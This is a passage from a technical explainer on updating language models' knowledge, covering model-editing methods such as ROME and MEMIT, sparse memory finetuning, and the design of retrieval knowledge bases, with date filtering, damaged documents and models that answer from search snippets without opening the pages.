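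Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches and called the result MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same goal, except that ROME must store its fact exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise among all old and new facts. Its change to the table is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

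where K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the gaps between the desired values and the current ones. C₀ plays the role of C in ROME, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old facts.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it changes six layers. The first closes about a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so the method recalculates the keys after each change.

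Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J and measured accuracy on the edited facts, on rewordings of them and on unrelated facts:

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

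MEMIT stored nearly all the new facts with little harm to unrelated ones, while repeated ROME edits badly damaged the model. MEMIT also worked for thousands of edits to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

### Facts that an edit should change but doesn't

Suppose a developer edits a model to replace Anna Berg with David Osei as chief executive of Halden Pumps. The model should then also give Osei's birthplace when asked where the company's chief executive was born. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested several editing methods and found that the edits often failed to carry over to related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and accuracy falls further as the number of steps grows.

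This happens partly because ROME's edit applies to the key that "Halden Pumps" produces, and a question that names only Osei produces a different key. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit is more likely to spread to another fact if the two facts have similar gradients. Facts with similar gradients aren't always logically connected, so an edit can fail to update a fact that follows from it and change one that doesn't.

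MEMIT also has trouble with facts that change over time. It takes each edit as a subject, a relation and an answer, and allows only one answer for each subject and relation. The model therefore can't learn that Berg ran the company until October 2026 and Osei afterwards unless the developer writes the date into the relation.

Even a change in the format of the prompt can keep an edited model from giving the new answer. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts using prompts written as questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" When they gave the model the start of a statement instead ("The architect of Villa Kampen is"), it failed to produce the new answer about 70% of the time.

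### What happens after many edits

A news service would need to edit its model every day. Gupta and colleagues tested repeated editing on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with sequences of 1,000 made-up facts, each about a different subject. The editing method ROME stored nearly every new fact at first, but the models gradually forgot earlier edits, and the editing also changed related facts that should have stayed the same. The models' scores fell on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

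After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, a single edit made the model suddenly collapse. It forgot almost all the earlier edits, couldn't do the language tasks and soon stopped accepting new facts. Such "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, so a developer could watch for unusually large changes and reject them. Rejecting them would not stop the gradual decline that came before the collapse.

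In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, using real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They compared copies of the database from February to July 2024 and turned the new and changed entries into 506,035 questions with answers, a benchmark they call WikiBigEdit. They then fed the changes in date order to five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights.

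| Method | Result on WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Collapsed within the first few hundred edits |
| WISE, which keeps edited weights in a separate memory | Fell back to the accuracy of the unedited model within 10,000 edits |
| LoRA | Worked well for about 100,000 edits, then declined to the starting level or below |
| LoRA, blended with its earlier weights after each period | Learned more slowly but kept improving on plain LoRA after about 100,000 edits |
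| Retrieval | Near-perfect on the original questions throughout |

MEMIT's failure is consistent with its earlier success because Meng and colleagues inserted their 10,000 facts in one batch, and whether facts are inserted together or in sequence matters more than how many there are.

Retrieval had an advantage in this test because its store held the benchmark's own questions and answers, so the software only had to find the matching pair. A company's store would hold documents, in which the answer is harder to find. Retrieval's accuracy fell to 79% on reworded questions and to 66% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. On questions that combined two facts, retrieval was barely more accurate than the original model, because it found both facts only 10% of the time. Answers also took up to twice as long with retrieval.

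Many of the Wikidata changes also involve facts about the past, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser. The benchmark therefore tests adding obscure facts as well as replacing outdated ones. Even so, its results are strong evidence against using ROME and MEMIT for a continuous stream of updates, since ordinary LoRA did better without requiring more computation per answer.

Researchers have since developed steadier editing methods. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies a form of normalisation meant to keep a model stable as edits accumulate, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also addresses stability. But *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still describes forgetting and collapse as problems of existing methods, and its own solution looks up the relevant edits for each question, much as retrieval does. In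 *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method, RoSE, scored 67.3% after 20 edits to Llama 3.1 8B but 59.2% after 40. A large company could easily have 40 facts to update in a week. Editing could suit a single urgent correction if the developer tests the related facts afterwards.

### Sparse memory finetuning

ROME inserts a fact into a table that the model also uses for everything else. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model with a large memory and has each token use only a tiny part of it. A million slots, each with a key and a value, replace the feed-forward part of one middle layer. For each token, the model does four separate look-ups, picks the 32 slots whose keys match best in each, and combines their values.

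Training every slot that the new text touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and other text uses rarely. It borrows a formula from document search, called TF-IDF, which ranks words in the same way:

score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) × log((|B| + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch of text uses slot i, |B| is the number of background batches, and bᵢ is how many of them use slot i. Lin and colleagues took 1,000 background batches from ordinary web text.

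Suppose a batch about Halden Pumps uses memory slots 10,000 times. It uses one slot 200 times, but all 1,000 background batches also use that slot, so its score is 0.02 × log(1001/1001) = 0. It uses a second slot only 40 times, but just two background batches use that one, so its score is 0.004 × log(1001/3) ≈ 0.023. Training changes the value in the second slot but not the first. The method trains only the highest-scoring slots in each batch, 500 for single facts and 10,000 for documents, and freezes the rest of the model.

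Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, with several wordings of each. They then measured how far its score had fallen on Natural Questions, a separate set of general questions:

| Method | Drop on older questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

With the sparse method, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the others. In a further test, the model was trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, expanded with the Active Reading method described earlier. All three methods performed about equally well on new questions, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting.

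A model can learn a fact by changing a small number of slots. Different wordings of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 slots, and training even fewer could be enough. The model needed to change only 25 to learn that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

This small model knew little to begin with, so the percentages exaggerate how much knowledge was lost. Models without the memory scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions in comparison runs that barely trained them. Lin and colleagues also used a different optimizer for the sparse method than for the others, though the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same one. More importantly, they didn't compare it with replay, which works with any model.

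Most existing models have no such memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pretraining and again reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' reasoning. It also tests choosing slots by KL divergence, which retains more when the new text gives only a weak signal. Lin and colleagues left larger models for later work.

### The sleep framework

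Behrouz and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, add new weights for new knowledge. An October 2026 Google Research blog post, *The sleep framework*, presents their method as a way for models to keep learning facts after release. The name comes from the idea that the brain turns recent experiences into lasting memories during sleep.

The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. A fast block adapts to recent text but soon overwrites what it learned, while slower blocks change less often. Before a fast block changes, the model stops taking in new text and moves the block's knowledge to the next slower one:

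1. Calculate the fast block's update without applying it yet.
2. Add a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. Train only these new weights, so that the model with the fast update predicts the same text as the model without it. The training text comes from the model itself. Reinforcement learning also rewards it for continuing a passage as its earlier version did.
4. Apply the fast update, and clear the small sets of weights that earlier rounds added to the fast block.

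The old weights in the slower block stay frozen during the transfer, so it can't overwrite what they hold.

In the next phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes its own training examples about the new material. It also uses a randomly chosen part of its weights, to encourage unusual combinations of ideas. Software selects promising examples and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy improves, the model receives a reward for writing that example. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also learns to write useful training text.

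To test factual learning, they gave models passages from a reading-comprehension test, SQuAD, and later asked questions without the passages.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary model | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |

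Most of the gain comes from the self-written examples, since accuracy falls by about 10 points or more without them. SEAL already used such examples, and the full sleep method beats it by only 2 to 3 points. These scores measure how well the model learned the new passages, not how much older knowledge it kept.

A translation test gives better evidence about forgetting. The models learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other, having seen neither language in pretraining. A model that relied only on its context window lost most of what it had gained. A model with three rounds of consolidation translated almost as well as when it had learned each language separately.

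The method also raised Qwen3 8B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving out the added weights lowered the result by only one point, so most of the gain came from the way the model was trained. Behrouz and colleagues updated models with at most 8 billion weights. Google's involvement doesn't mean that its Gemini models use the method.

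### Retrievable Gradients

*Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) stores the weight change that each document would cause and applies it only when a question requires it. Removing the change after each question prevents damage from building up.

They divide a collection into passages of up to 200 tokens. For each one, they calculate the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss, but only for a small set of LoRA weights, and save it alongside the text. When a question arrives, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages. The software adds up their gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ and takes one step:

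θ_question = θ* − α (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The model answers with these temporary weights and then returns to θ*. The prompt doesn't get longer because it doesn't include the passages themselves.

Doing this with ordinary gradients made the models less accurate than they were with no help at all. Such gradients make a model better at reproducing a passage, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model that can reproduce a passage can't necessarily answer questions about it. Su and colleagues therefore first train the starting weights θ* and the step sizes α on questions with known answers, until one step on the right passages helps the model answer.

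They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on nine sets of questions. The fairest comparison is with models that had also practised on such questions. For the 8-billion-weight model, the averages by subject were:

| Method | General knowledge | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no documents | 36.9 | 73.8 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned, documents in the prompt | 43.5 | 73.7 | 66.8 |
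| Retrievable Gradients | 43.7 | 83.8 | 65.6 |
| Retrievable Gradients and documents in the prompt | 49.3 | 84.8 | 67.7 |

On its own, the method clearly beats ordinary retrieval only in law, where adding documents to the prompt didn't help at all. The more useful result is that it works well combined with retrieval, especially on general knowledge.

Su and colleagues also added 10,000 documents in stages to the 8-billion-weight model. With continued pretraining, the average score rose from 30.7 after 2,500 documents to 31.9 after 7,500, then dropped to 27.8. With stored gradients, it rose from 37.7 to 44.1. Part of this rise occurred because the larger collection contained more of the passages needed to answer the questions. But the model's permanent weights never changed, so damage from successive additions could not accumulate.

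Calculating a gradient for the largest model took 84 milliseconds per passage, and applying the stored gradients took at most 15 milliseconds per question. Storage is a bigger drawback than computing time. Even for the smallest model, the gradients for each passage take up a few hundred kilobytes, compared with about one for its text, so a million passages would require several hundred gigabytes.

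The starting weights also have to suit the subject. When Su and colleagues trained them on general questions and then used the 3-billion-weight model for medicine, it scored 45.5, compared with 59.7 without any added knowledge. Further training on medical questions raised the score to 61.7. The developer has to recalculate every stored gradient each time the starting weights change. Halden Pumps could add the news about Osei in a fraction of a second, but, as with ordinary retrieval, this would help only if the search found the right passage.

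## How to build and maintain an external knowledge base

The hard part of retrieval-augmented generation is getting the right version of the right passage into the prompt when someone asks.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model with 400 million weights to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and tested whether replacing the copy would update the answers without retraining the model. They asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, it was right at most 12% of the time.

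### From a document to an answer

A typical system works in seven steps:

1. Collect the documents, and record the source, version and dates of validity of each.
2. Split them into passages short enough for several to fit in a prompt. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
3. Index the passages by their words, by their meaning, or both.
4. Search the index for passages that match the question, and keep perhaps 50.
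5. Re-rank these with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together, and keep the best five or so.
6. Insert them into the prompt with the question, each with its title and date.
7. Have the model answer from the passages and cite the ones it used.

The standard formula for searching by words is BM25. It scores a passage by the words the passage shares with the question. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages get no advantage just for containing more words. BM25 is good at finding names and part numbers, but it can miss a passage about "paid holiday" when the question uses the term "annual leave".

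To search by meaning, the system uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between a question's vector q and a passage's vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product of the two vectors, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96, while a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.

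Lewis and colleagues compared the two kinds of search. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, their best system answered 44.0% correctly with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. BM25 did slightly better than embeddings at finding evidence for or against short claims, perhaps because most of the claims named a particular person or place. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results.

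Citations let a reader open a passage and check the answer against it. They don't prove that the model used the passage, because it can cite one and still answer from what it learned in training.

### When the old and new versions are both in the store

Suppose Halden Pumps gave its employees 20 days of annual leave until the end of 2025 and has given them 25 since. Both staff handbooks are in the store. In December 2026 an employee asks, "How many days of annual leave do I get?" The search might produce these scores, invented for illustration:

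| Passage | Valid | Similarity | Rank | Rank after a date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees get 20 days of annual leave a year. | 2019 to 2025 | 0.86 | 1 | Removed |
| From January 2026 the leave entitlement rises to 25 days, of which staff may carry over five until March. | From 2026 | 0.82 | 2 | 1 |
| Employees get full pay for their first 10 days of sick leave. | From 2022 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

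The old passage ranks first because its wording is closer to the question's. If the software passes on only the top result, the employee will read "20 days" with a citation to a real company handbook. Better embeddings wouldn't necessarily help, because nothing in the question favors 25 over 20.

Naming a version in the question doesn't ensure that the search will favor that version's page. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (*VersionRAG*, 2025) asked about a setting in version 2.0 of the programming library PyTorch. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because that version doesn't have the setting, while the pages for later versions describe it.

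Embedding models are also poor at comparing numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of them on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike as text. On average, the 24 models picked the closer of two quantities 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports accuracy no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers, so embedding models may also handle questions that name a year poorly.

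The most reliable fix is to remove every passage that was not valid on the date in question before ranking the rest. The 25-day policy then comes first, even though its score hasn't changed. If the employee asks about leave in 2025, the same filter removes the new policy and keeps the old one. Documents with version numbers need a version filter instead, because a date doesn't always identify a single version. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

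Deleting the old handbook also corrects today's answer, but the system can no longer answer questions about 2025, and might give 25 days for that year too. Deletion works only if it reaches every copy, including the indexed passages, translations and old email attachments. It is still the right choice for text that the company must not keep, such as a former employee's personal records.

Filtering greatly improved accuracy in tests by Stuhlmann and colleagues. They wrote 869 questions about software documents that existed in several versions. Plain retrieval answered between 34% and 58% correctly, depending on the language model. With GPT-5.4 mini, a simple filter on document and version raised the score from 40.5% to 85.5%. On 547 questions about amended UK laws, plain retrieval scored only 21% to 26%.

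A filter can't help if neither handbook mentions the change, because no single passage then states when leave went up. The full VersionRAG system compares consecutive versions when it builds the index and stores a description of each difference. With GPT-5.4 mini, this raised accuracy on such unstated changes from 59% to 86%.

Favouring recent documents works less well than a filter. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. With no preference for newer text, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Marking down older documents reduced the share with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. Re-ranking made both current and outdated passages slightly easier to find. Outdated passages do harm even when the search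 also finds the current one. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 93% of questions correctly with the current passage and two irrelevant ones, but only 81% with an outdated passage added.

A preference for recent text can also rank old rules too low when they still apply. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) combines similarity with scores for freshness, trust and links to other passages. By default, a passage's freshness halves every 30 days while it is valid, and drops to 0.05 once it expires. Taken literally, these defaults give a policy still in force a lower freshness score than an expired one after about 130 days. The method doubled accuracy, from 31% to 62%, in a small test with artificial policies, but a company handbook would need a much slower decay or none.

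Upkeep is otherwise mostly routine. When a document changes, the software needs to re-index only the affected passages. In Xu's test, this cut the embedding work after a one-word edit by 77%. Xu also archives old versions instead of deleting them, so an auditor can see what the store contained when the system gave a particular answer. But if the company changes its embedding model, it has to re-index everything, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

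### A curated store or live web search

Many chatbots can search the web while answering. This saves developers the work of building a knowledge base, but they give up control over what the model reads.

| | Curated offline store | Live web search |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | As recent as the last update | Often includes today's news, along with outdated pages |
| Coverage | Only what the owner has added, including private documents | Most public subjects, but no private documents |
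| Privacy | Questions and documents can stay on the owner's computers | Search terms go to an outside company |
| Who can write to it | People the owner has approved | Anyone who can publish a web page |

An offline store is private only if the models that index it and answer from it also run on the owner's computers. Stuhlmann and colleagues warn that their own system sends document text to outside AI companies at both stages. If a company's employees share the store, the search also has to be limited to documents each user is allowed to read, or an employee could ask about a colleague's salary and get an answer from the payroll file.

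Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, compared the two approaches on German law. They used a language model to write questions about changes in six statutes, and legal experts kept 312 of the 697 they reviewed. Of these, 115 depend on amendments made after the tested models' cutoffs. In one of them, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter that January.

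For the curated store, the software finds the date of the events in the question, removes all versions of the law that were not in force then, and has the model name the relevant statute. It then finds paragraphs within that statute, either by embedding search or by showing the model the table of contents. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on the legal outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. The average scores were 0.78 to 0.88 with the curated store and 0.25 to 0.67 with web search. Without documents, the models scored 0.08 to 0.21 on reasoning and on applying the right version. They did better on the outcome, since many of the questions have only two possible answers. The table shows how often an answer received full marks:

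| Source | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.0% | 0% | 24.3% | 0% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 3.5% | 63.5% | 17.4% |
| Curated store, embedding search | 83.5% | 49.6% | 87.0% | 51.3% |
| Curated store, table of contents | 83.5% | 46.1% | 83.5% | 49.6% |

The two ways of searching the store did about equally well, but accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter. Web search did especially poorly on old law, scoring 0.20 to 0.24 lower on questions about events before October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text of a statute.

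The comparison somewhat favors the curated store, because the questions came from the same collection of statutes that the store contained. A real law firm's store will have gaps. Both models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may search the web more carefully. But the date filter would still be an advantage, since web pages seldom include usable dates for when a rule applied. A curated store is the better choice where someone can list the documents that matter, as with statutes or company policies, while web search is better for questions about events that nobody could have prepared for.

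### Storing facts as records

A knowledge base can also store individual facts instead of passages. Each record has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Halden Pumps – chief executive – David Osei". Correcting a record replaces the old fact, so no outdated sentence remains for the search to find.

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to look up records while writing. When a model is about to state a fact, it produces a special token for the relation, followed by the subject's name. The software pauses the model, finds the matching record and inserts the object, then the model continues the sentence. The researchers trained the models on about 37,000 generated paragraphs containing such look-ups, but left the inserted facts out of the training loss so that the models would learn to look them up instead of memorising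 them.

To test updates, the researchers gave each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. Without further training, the 4-billion-weight model gave the new answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions. An ordinary model of the same size, with the new records in its prompt, did so for 87.3% of questions overall and 77.8% of those about the best-known entities. Models that had to learn the new facts by fine-tuning needed hundreds of training steps to approach acceptable accuracy.

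KARLA's remaining errors came mostly from querying the wrong relation or matching a name to the wrong entity. On separate test paragraphs, the same model gave the right subject 99.7% of the time but the right relation only 91.2% of the time. For example, a model might correctly retrieve the name of a company's founder but use it where the chief executive's name belongs.

The design has other limits. The model is limited to a fixed list of relations, 99 in the general-knowledge version, and adding one requires more training. If a record is missing, the model uses its weights instead, although the software can mark which facts came from the store. If several records match, the software picks one at random, so Halden Pumps would have to delete Berg's record or use separate relations for current and former chief executives. Records also cover only part of a longer text. When the 4-billion-weight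 model wrote short biographies, Wikipedia supported only 59% of its claims, compared with 34% when the store was empty.

### What damaged documents do to answers

Knowledge bases pick up errors from careless typing, bad scans and documents that disagree. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much different kinds of damage matter. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles that state the right answer, and had a language model make damaged copies of each. They then tested five models on 700 of the questions, controlling which copies the search could find. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

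| Documents available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Undamaged | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic sentences added | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Typing errors in numbers | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction added | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
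| Right answer replaced by a wrong one | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| All copies together | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

False statements and contradictions lowered scores by between 10 and 71 percentage points, while irrelevant padding lowered them by at most 5. With false statements in the knowledge base, every model did worse than with no documents. Qwen scored higher than Claude Opus without documents, but 45 points lower when the documents were wrong. A model's general knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform with a bad knowledge base.

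Typing errors would do more harm in practice than they did here. The damaged articles still gave the letter of the correct option, so a model could answer correctly despite a wrong digit. In the leave policy, the number is the answer, so a handbook that said 52 days instead of 25 would give the wrong answer.

The models did fairly well with all the copies together, even though about 79% of the passages they received were damaged. They also received some undamaged passages, and many of the damaged ones contained the right answer. A good average score on a messy store can therefore hide the questions for which every available passage is wrong.

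The tests used artificial documents and damage from a single model, so the percentages don't predict the error rate of a real company's system. The ranking of the types of damage is more useful because it suggests that maintainers should look for outdated and contradictory statements before removing irrelevant text. Someone who plants false passages can also write them to rank highly for a particular question.

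### When the search doesn't find what the model needs

Even an accurate store is no use if the search fails. The common failures can look alike to the user but need different repairs:

| Failure | Example | What the user sees | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is missing | Nobody added the 2026 handbook | An outdated answer, a guess or "I don't know" | Add the document, and tell the model to admit when no passage answers the question |
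| The document was split badly | The heading "Part-time staff" is in one passage and "15 days" in the next | A correct figure applied to the wrong people | Split at headings, and repeat the heading in every passage |
| Other passages outrank it | Forty old memos mention annual leave | An answer from a related or outdated memo | Filter by date, re-rank, or pass on more passages |
| The answer needs two passages | One gives 25 days, and another says that new staff earn leave month by month | A confident answer that ignores the second rule | Search separately for each part of the question |

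A developer can tell these failures apart by looking up the correct passage by hand and checking where it ranked in the search results. The passage may be missing from the store. If it is there but incomplete, the document was split badly. If it is complete but ranked too low, for example thirtieth, the search placed too many other passages above it. If the model received everything it needed and still answered wrongly, it misused the evidence.

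Ouyang and colleagues report that a search with no preference for newer text placed the current document among the top five results for 87% of questions and among the top 50 for 96%. For about 8% of questions, then, the search found the document but ranked it too low for a system that passes on only five. Passing on all 50 would recover most of those, but it would make the prompt longer and more expensive, and would raise the share of questions with an outdated document among those passed on from 88% to 97%. Re-ranking and filtering are therefore better first steps than passing on more text.

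A missing passage is hard to notice because the model may answer anyway. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using its weights or indirect clues in the text. If a fact has changed since the training cutoff, a model that answers from its weights will give the old answer.

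Prior and colleagues reduced the risk of bad splits by searching short pieces of text but giving the model the full legal paragraph each piece came from. This keeps an exception with its rule, but fewer results fit in the same space.

They also tested questions that need several provisions. In one, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the client loses €1.2 million. The model has to combine the auditor's duties with the limit on liability, which was €1 million at the time and has since risen to €1.5 million. With embedding search, ChatGPT-5.2's average score for the outcome fell from 0.73 on single-provision questions to 0.60 on these. For the other combinations of model and search method, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Retrieval did far worse on the two-fact questions in the WikiBigEdit test described earlier. The legal system had an easier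 task, because it first identified the right statute and searched only there.

### What retrieval leaves unchanged

Retrieved passages give the model facts for one answer but don't improve its skills, just as a manual in the prompt won't turn a model that writes poor code into a good programmer. With the same store and embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 79% of questions about older versions of German law, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so on only 50%. Even on the post-cutoff questions, where the store helped most, only about half of the answers received full marks for reasoning.

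The model also keeps the background assumptions it formed in training. This may be why most of the models tested by Dai and colleagues did somewhat worse on newer articles even when given the article. Retrieval corrects an assumption only if the search returns a passage that contradicts it. Suppose a manager at Halden Pumps asks for a welcome letter to new staff from the chief executive. The search returns welcome letters from earlier years, and the model signs the new one "Anna Berg". The announcement of Osei's appointment is in the store, but a search for welcome letters is unlikely to return it.

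## Why models give outdated answers despite retrieved evidence

A model can give an outdated answer even when the search has found the current one. For example, it may still name Berg when the search results include the announcement of Osei's appointment. It may have read the announcement but still answered from its weights, or it may have answered without reading the announcement. Researchers call a disagreement between a retrieved passage and the model's parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict.

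When the prompt contains only one clear passage, the model nearly always follows it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and well-known facts were the hardest to override.

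Earlier studies disagreed about how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. In one, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, while in another they followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the researchers made their false passages. The first study swapped one name in an existing text, so the rest of the text still fitted the old answer. The second used fluent text written to support the false claim.

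Real search results are often messier than either. A search for the head of Halden Pumps might return the announcement, three old profiles of Berg and a news item that mentions both people.

### Answering without opening the page

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as a footballer's club, a company's quarterly revenue or a warning on a drug label. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten saved search results for each fact, which always included a page with the current answer. The models could open pages or answer from the snippets, the short extracts shown under each result.

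Luna was given the date, 8 August 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Searches with no page opened | Answers that the cited page contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
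| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, saved results | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

With the saved results, the models correctly answered between 85.8% and 95.4% of the questions they didn't decline. Search helped every model, raising scores by 27 to 42 percentage points when they had to judge whether a statement was accurate. How often a model opened pages depended on both the model and the search tool, since Luna skipped them five times as often with its own search.

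Across all seven configurations, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. For the open models on sports questions, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. The snippets included the old club for about 70% of the sports facts, and the current club about as often.

These comparisons don't prove that skipping the page caused the errors. Qwen3 8B was the least accurate model and also opened the fewest pages, so part of the gap may come from weaker models. Gemma without reasoning opened far fewer pages than gpt-oss-120b but did as well on open questions.

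Walters and colleagues got better evidence by testing 50 outdated claims that named an athlete's former club, this time with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. When Gemma had to search, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims and did not open a page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. gpt-oss-20b went from accepting 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, but Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16. Some of the improvement may have come from removing the other search results, which often named the old club.

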